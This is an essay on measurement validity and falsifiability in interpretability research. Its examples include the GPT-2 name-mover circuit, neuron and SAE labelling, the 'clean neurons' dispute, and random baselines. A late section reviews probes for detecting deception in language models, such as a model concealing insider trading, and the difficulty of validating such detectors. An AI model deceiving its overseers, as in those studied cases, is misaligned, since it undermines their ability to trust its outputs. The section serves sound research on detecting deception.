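# Measurement validity and falsifiability in interpretability research

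## What interpretability claims say and what evidence they need

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute on the way from input to output, and how those computations produce their behaviour. People design the procedure by which a network learns, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this does not settle what the network learns. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, and they report their findings as claims, for example that a neuron responds to a concept, that a set of components produces a behaviour, or that a network carries out a certain algorithm.

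Measurement validity and falsifiability are ideas from older experimental sciences that apply to interpretability claims. Measurement validity is the degree to which an experiment measures what the researchers think it measures. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some result that an experiment could produce. Both need special care with neural networks, which contain so many numbers to search that some will fit almost any explanation by chance.

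### Basic terms and methods

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network computes for a given input. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. The simplest interpretability claims link a neuron to a concept, for example that the neuron is active whenever a text mentions the colour blue. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which is why much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying features.

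A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations (a particular mix of many neurons' values). Definitions differ in how much they require, so readers can infer little from the word alone about what an experimenter has established. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect the behaviour tied to it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence.

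Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active units out of many. Training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

averaged over many activations a. The encoder φ turns an activation into the SAE's units and the decoder ψ turns the units back. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises total activity in the units, and λ sets the balance between them. Each unit then counts as a candidate feature. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, so the meaning of a unit is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

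A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They might collect the activations for ten thousand words, label each word as noun or verb, train the probe on most of the words and test it on the rest.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They usually find circuits by changing activations and observing the effect on the output. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and its results depend partly on the inputs and output measure the experimenter picks.

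### How GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary"

A circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) serves as a running example. The paper studies how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

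A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since the ratio is e^3.56. The correct name outscored the other in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because other words also receive some probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model on the same task. A stricter scoring rule or a different set of sentences could explain why this is lower than 99.3%.

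GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how much weight to give the positions up to that point (it "attends" to those with high weight) and passes on a transformed version of the information there. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, finds all the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

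| Class | Heads | Proposed function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
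| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The total of 26 includes one duplicate-token head and two induction heads that the paper's appendix calls "fuzzy" because their attention is less clear-cut. The abstract on the ICLR conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives a total of 28. The paper's figure of 1.1% is the circuit's share of all pairs of a head and a word position, whereas the 26 heads are about 18% of the model's 144 heads.

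To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appeared twice. With those heads ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than in the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They used "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behavior on a stated measure. The experiment did not ablate the model's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), although the model could not do the task once the researchers had removed every MLP after the first layer. The claim is therefore about attention heads, and what the MLPs contribute remained open.

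### A ladder of claims

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by a hierarchy that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts with association (does A go together with B?), moves up to intervention (does changing A change B?) and ends with counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not license a claim at the next. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience and cut the ground more finely. They separate the role of a component from the way components fit together, and both from what stays constant across conditions and networks. Combined, the two schemes give a ladder of five claims. For the Mary and John sentence they would read:

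1. A probe can decode from the activations which name occurred twice.
2. The network uses that information to choose its answer.
3. A given head has a certain role, such as copying the name it attends to.
4. The network runs the three-step algorithm.
5. The account holds for other sentences and other models.

The first claim, **decoding**, requires only that a probe predict the property on examples it was not trained on. This means that knowing the activation h changes the probability of the property y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a chat model turns down a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from one layer's activations, refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. Hu and colleagues cite similar results from neuroscience,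 where an object's category was decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

To show that a model uses an activation h, a researcher has to change h. In Pearl's notation, do(h := h̃) means setting h to a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run. The claim is that p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the network. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a matching one with three unrelated names. They took one head's activation from the second run, held all other heads at their values from the first, and recomputed the logits. Patching three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads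 name movers. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

Such a result is an average over the tested sentences, and it depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers and let the other heads react, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. This choice also matters for counterfactual claims, Pearl's top level. A researcher can run the same sentence through a network repeatedly, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Even so, another run does not by itself settle whether the answer depended on those heads, because the effect differs according to whether the other heads stay frozen or react. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a counterfactual claim needs a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed.

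**Role.** Evidence that a component matters does not establish what it does. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, while permanently lesioning it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden effect came largely from disrupting downstream regions. To identify a component's role, an experiment has to distinguish between competing explanations of what the component does.

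Wang and colleagues tested the name movers without using the task. They took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring words. It was in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads might be passing on which name to avoid, or which position, so the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences that changed the two signals separately. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" got a higher logit than "Mary". Reversing the name signal alone only lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. The sum 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, with each signal scored +1 if intact and −1 if reversed, fits the results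 with an average error of 7% of the original difference. So the heads carry both signals, and position has more than twice the effect of name. Describing the heads as inhibiting "John" would be true but would leave out the role of position.

The claim that a network implements an algorithm needs evidence about what passes between its parts, as well as what each part does. The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get it from elsewhere, and the duplicate-token and induction heads were the candidates. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of those heads with output from sentences in which the position signal was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement output came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was under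 8% of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. These results support the claim that the earlier heads supply a position and the S-inhibition heads pass it on. They are weaker evidence that the three-step description is right for the network as a whole. To test that, researchers try to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network and intervene on both, an approach known as causal abstraction.

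**Other inputs and models.** The fifth and top claim needs evidence from new sentences and new networks. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that a small set of heads directly drives the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. Work that Hu and colleagues cite suggests that an algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. The fifth claim can therefore hold for the three-step algorithm but not for the 26 heads that carry it out, and a paper that makes the claim should specify which it means.

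Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than their methods support. They assigned each claim a level in Pearl's causal hierarchy based on common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They acknowledge that authors may use these verbs out of convention, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### Validity, reliability, identifiability and falsifiability

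The ladder ranks claims by strength. A second set of terms, mostly from psychology and the social sciences, classifies the ways the evidence for a claim can fail.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. For example, Wang and colleagues picked out eight "backup name movers" by their effect on the output after knocking out the name movers, using a 2% cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John". The researchers measured how much each head contributed after the knockout, but the label names a function, and it fits only about half of the heads.

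An experiment has internal validity if the factor that the researchers point to caused the effect under the conditions they tested, and external validity if the result carries over to other conditions. One experiment in the paper illustrates both. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, then repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause it to make errors, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The extra sentence also made the text longer, which might have caused the errors by itself, but the error rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence contained "John" instead. This control gives the experiment its internal validity. The evidence for the circuit's external validity was weaker. On the new sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to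 the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern never arose in the sentences the researchers had used to work out the circuit, and they did not claim to understand it.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. The paper gives the full model's average logit difference as 3.56 in one place and 3.55 in another, which suggests that this measurement is reliable. The 87% has no confidence interval, so a reader cannot tell how much it would change with another sample of sentences. A method for finding circuits can also be unreliable. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies a checklist to a toy explanation of a circuit for the same task. The explanation meets most of the criteria but offers no evidence that a different random start, or a different choice between equally dispensable components, would give the same circuit.

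A reliable measurement can still be consistent with several explanations. Identifiability means that the evidence and the stated criteria single out one of them. When they don't, Joshi and colleagues call the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish an equivalence class. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a "naïve" 13-head version that omits the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. The naïve circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the smaller circuit.

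The researchers preferred the larger circuit because of a further criterion, completeness, which makes a falsifiable prediction. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing any set of heads K from the circuit should do the same damage as removing K from the whole model. With F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit and M for the model, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. This is a demanding requirement, and there are far too many sets to test them all. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time, and the naïve circuit did not. But when they searched step by step for the K with the largest gap, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference of 3.56, and the two circuits did about equally badly. The paper reports this failure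 of the completeness prediction.

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 website with no named author, is one proposal for applying these terms systematically. It divides validity into five types: construct, internal, external, measurement (whether the instrument is trustworthy) and interpretive (whether the evidence supports the interpretation). It sorts about 27 criteria under these types and treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest type. The site's page *The Five Validity Types* acknowledges that no published paper has reached the top grade. The weakest-type rule guards against one high score hiding weaknesses elsewhere, but a grade that no paper has reached cannot help readers distinguish between existing papers.

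Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the Mary and John circuit "causally suggestive". The main gaps it identifies are in testing whether the same heads also serve other tasks and in ruling out rival circuits. Those criticisms of the paper are fair, but some entries are wrong. In places the page presents the 87% figure as the loss from ablating the circuit, when it is the share that survives after ablating everything else. It also lists the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads as unpatched, although Wang and colleagues patched it.

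## Whether a label names what a neuron, feature or probe responds to

Wang and colleagues named eight heads "backup name movers" after one effect on the output, and the name fitted only about half of them. Researchers name neurons, SAE features and probes in similar ways, often with less checking. A label such as "legal language" implies that a unit is active on legal text and inactive on other text. An experiment could disprove either claim, but researchers usually check only one of them when choosing a label.

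### How a unit gets its label

To label a unit, a researcher runs the network over a large sample of text, records the unit's activation on every token and sorts the results. A person or a language model then reads the passages with the highest activations and writes a short description of what they share. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions, has an entry for unit 9058 of an SAE on layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open language model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labeled the unit "James Haley or names like James+last name". The text sample has 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in all. Readers can't tell from the label whether the unit is also active on "James" alone, or on other first names with a surname, so the label is a hypothesis to test on new text.

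Suppose that a unit labelled "legal language" is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million. Legal language makes up 10,000 of the million, and 900 of the unit's 1,000 tokens fall within it. Then:

precision = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

recall = 900 / 10,000 = 9%

Precision is the share of the unit's activity that fits the label, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit is active. The top examples all come from the 1,000 active tokens, so they can't be used to measure recall. They are also the strongest activations, so if the 100 exceptions are weak, the top twenty examples will all be legal text and the label will look perfect. Yet anyone who used the unit to find legal text would miss 91% of it. Perhaps the unit responds only to indemnity clauses and needs a narrower label.

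Even the precision can depend on the text sample. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They drew sentences from four collections: Wikipedia, books, questions from the website Quora, and a question-answering dataset. For a given neuron, they looked for a common pattern in the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most. The ten from one collection often had an obvious theme, while those from another often had a different theme or none. Directions that mix many neurons gave the same result.

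This happens partly because BERT places text from different sources in different regions of its activation space, so the top sentences from one source reflect the local layout of that region. Each source also covers only a narrow range of English. A researcher who used only Wikipedia could have confidently written a label and seen no sign that it was wrong.

### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, automated both the writing and the testing of labels in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and wrote a description. GPT-4 then received only the description and some fresh passages, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses â and the true activations a:

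score = cov(a, â) / (σₐ σ_â)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the guesses and the true values rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A low score can mean that the description is wrong or too vague, or that GPT-4 applied a good description badly.

Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 5,203 (1.7%) scored above 0.7 on a mixture of each neuron's top passages and random ones. A score of 0.7 means that the guesses accounted for about half of the variation in activation (0.7² = 0.49). On random passages alone, only 732 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.7 with the same descriptions, so the choice of test text changed the count sevenfold. Random text is a harsher and noisier test because it contains few activations of a rarely active neuron.

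In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took some of the highest-scoring descriptions and tested whether each neuron was active on all the strings its description covered, and only on those. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates. A description can correlate highly with a neuron's activity and still have many errors, because the test passages may include very little text where the concept occurs but the neuron is inactive. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found that they had little or no causal role in how the model used the concept.

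The choice of score also matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), proposed two sanity checks for scores. One deletes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the other adds as many random false labels as there are correct ones. Either change corrupts much of the labelling, so a useful score should fall.

| Score | Correct labels | Half of them deleted | Equal number of false ones added |
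|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Recall | 9% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The false labels leave precision unchanged, and the deletions leave recall unchanged. Accuracy, the share of tokens on which unit and concept agree, barely changes because nearly all tokens are neither legal nor active, and it rises slightly after the deletions. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), falls in both cases, as does the correlation. In the paper's experiments, many commonly used scores failed at least one of the checks, while F1 and correlation were among the few that passed both. A score that passes both is sensitive to bad labels, but a high score does not prove that the unit has learned the concept, since units in networks with random weights can also score well.

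Some units have no single good label. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups and produces a separate description for each group. Together, the descriptions can cover more of the neuron's activity without relying on one vague label. But K is another setting the researcher can adjust, and with enough groups a list of descriptions will fit any neuron.

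### The dispute over "clean" neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron because they rarely occur together. SAEs became popular as a way to separate these concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE units. This weakened one argument for SAEs, but a sparse set of neurons can still be hard to label.

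In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much stronger claim, arguing that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had started the automated interpretability project at OpenAI. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He compares these figures with the 1.7% from 2023, which he describes as the OpenAI project's most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported another of his estimates, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

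| | 2023 | 2026, older model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | roughly 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | GPT-4's description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Tools | GPT-4 | 2026 AI tools | 2026 AI tools |

In models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Each sign is called a pole. A neuron that was positive for ships and negative for tax law would have two clean poles, meaning that each responds to one topic, even though the two topics are unrelated. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and fewer would respond to a single topic overall.

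The two GPT-2 XL figures come from the same network, and sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools and the criterion. The 2023 criterion required a written description to predict activations token by token, whereas the 2026 figure counts neurons with one main meaning. A neuron can have one meaning and still fail the 2023 test if its description is apt but too vague to predict activations. Separating the effects of the tools and the criterion would require scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 criterion. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate on his blog, thezvi, also concluded that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable.

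Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on the definition of "one thing". In sets of neurons that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts that share nearer to 97%. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but a reader who saw only the first and last patterns might well call the neuron polysemantic.

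His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model. Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that the neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but he now describes it as a detector of V shapes. This label predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than that it detects only V shapes.

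Other parts of the argument are harder to test. In passages that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. He also recommends treating two or three meanings in one neuron as a group. If a neuron seems to respond to a mixture of things, then, it could be that nobody has looked hard enough, or the mixture could count as a group. Unless researchers fix in advance how broad a description may be, it is hard to say what result would lower the 90%. One of his descriptions, a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, shows how specific a single "concept" can become.

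Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected on similar grounds. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reported that he also doubted researchers could guarantee a complete picture of a neuron, even where they understand some of what it does. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron.

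The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), appeared on 10 November and bears on both objections. The researchers studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results do not directly test the 90% figure. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes, based on which components drive the neuron and which use its output, instead of assigning it one meaning. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with by far the largest causal effect. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called monosemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

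They also tested whether the descriptions predict anything:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated the neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo.
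- **Writing new inputs.** Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are better evidence than a judgement that the top examples look alike, because a bad description would fail them. The 95% accuracy is less informative than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. This precision would be much higher if most of the judge's errors were missed firings, so accuracy alone does not determine it.

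Nanda's worry about completeness applies to weak activations, which the simulation result leaves out. Tigges and colleagues partly address this worry in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the strong activations. But a small average change can hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, and those may be the inputs that matter most for safety.

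Later tests give mixed evidence on how far this extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) looked for the smallest share of neurons a model needs for each token if loss can rise by at most the same 2.9%. Across 23 open models, the share fell with size in every family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every label were right, explaining one prediction of the largest model would involve far more labels.

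According to the same post, neurons in an expert also look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. The result may not apply to Goodfire's model, because inneratom-ai had not run this check on it and its choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

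A neuron's label also depends on whether a researcher looks at what activates it or at what it outputs. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". The neuron's inputs make it look polysemantic, even though its output has a single function.

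Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for work on neurons, but it does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because it counts cases instead of neurons or poles and would miss a neuron that contributed different concepts on different occasions. As of 28 November, inneratom-ai had announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure but had not published the results.

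### Probes for truth and deception

A researcher chooses a probe's label before training it, by marking each example as having the property or not. High accuracy on new examples shows that the probe predicts these marks, but it may do so by detecting some other difference between the two sets of examples rather than the property itself.

The statements used to train and test a truth probe are usually marked true or false according to the facts, while the researcher often wants to know what the model takes to be true. The two differ wherever the model is mistaken. If the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 statements, a probe that perfectly reads the model's view will match the facts on only 950, and a probe that matched all 1,000 would have to be reading something else. Truth also tends to correlate with other properties, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still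 No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that probes trained on plain statements could fail to generalise to statements containing "not", which suggests that the probes had learned something correlated with truth in the training statements instead of truth itself.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid human marks altogether. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It then trains a probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

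[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term pushes the probe away from answering 0.5 every time. The hope is that the probe will find the model's knowledge because that knowledge has this consistent structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that other properties can also reduce both terms of the CCS loss to zero. Let h be 1 if the question has any given yes-or-no property, such as containing the letter q, and 0 if it does not. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero. A simple probe cannot represent every such property, so the proof does not show what CCS finds in practice. To test this, the researchers added a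 random word, "banana" or "shed", to texts about film reviews. The probe learned to predict the added word instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and probes sometimes predicted her opinion. The method seems to find whatever difference is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes knowledge.

Deception is harder to label, because the label has to capture the model's aim as well as the truth of what it writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two kinds of data. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on other situations, such as the model concealing insider trading. The area under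 the ROC curve (the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one) was between 0.96 and 0.999.

The probes' transfer to new situations is evidence that they picked up more than the wording of the instructions, but it does not establish that they detect an intention to deceive. Instructed lying, playing a dishonest character and hiding one's own conduct may share some other property that the probes respond to, such as writing a sentence that conflicts with earlier text. The researchers considered the probes' performance insufficient for a robust defence.

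Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the examples they need to test whether a deception probe detects deception. The test requires cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest, but a model might give the same false answer by mistake, while playing a part, or in an attempt to mislead. To tell these apart, a researcher needs evidence about the model's beliefs and aims, which is much of what the probe was meant to supply. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

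Labels are easier to check when readers can judge the property from the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readers cannot always tell from a transcript alone whether a model lied. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, collects 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. Existing detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie, and they did especially badly where the transcript alone was not enough to tell.

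## Comparison with random networks and simple baselines

A label can fit a unit well even if the network has learned nothing, because text has regularities and a unit may respond to one just because it is in the input. To find out how much of a result comes from learning, researchers run the same method on something that could not have learned the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights. The result is called a random baseline. If the method finds the same structure there, finding it in a trained network is not evidence of learning.

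A positive report is weak evidence if the method gives it almost as often for networks without the structure. Suppose a method reports a structure in 90% of the networks that have learned it and in 85% of those that have not. If a researcher initially thought both cases equally likely, a positive report would raise the probability that the network has learned the structure from 50% to only 90 / (90 + 85) = 51%. If the method reported the structure in only 5% of the networks that have not learned it, the probability would rise to 95%.

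Researchers can randomise or remove different parts of an experiment, and the choice determines which claim they test.

| Part randomised or removed | Part that stays the same | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Architecture, inputs and method | The network acquired the structure in training |
| The labels | Activations and type of probe | The probe reads the property from the activations instead of memorising examples |
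| The SAE's feature directions | The trained network | The SAE's scores depend on the directions it learned |
| A describing model's access to activations | The describing model and the questions | The descriptions contain more than the text would supply |

### Saliency maps

A well-known early example tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's classification of an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones.

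Randomising the network's higher layers altered plain gradient maps, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, but barely altered maps from a method called guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye were unlikely to notice that the maps barely depended on what those layers had learned.

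### Random labels and random weights for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison they made a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which tag went with which word. Their measure is

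selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer are about equally accurate at predicting real part-of-speech tags. But the probe with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it also memorises a good deal.

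In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They argued that a researcher who wants to measure how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available. Which side is right depends on the claim. Selectivity is useful for a claim that a property is easy to read from the activations, but low selectivity does not show that the information is absent. Nor can high selectivity show that the information came from training, because the control task does not change the network's weights.

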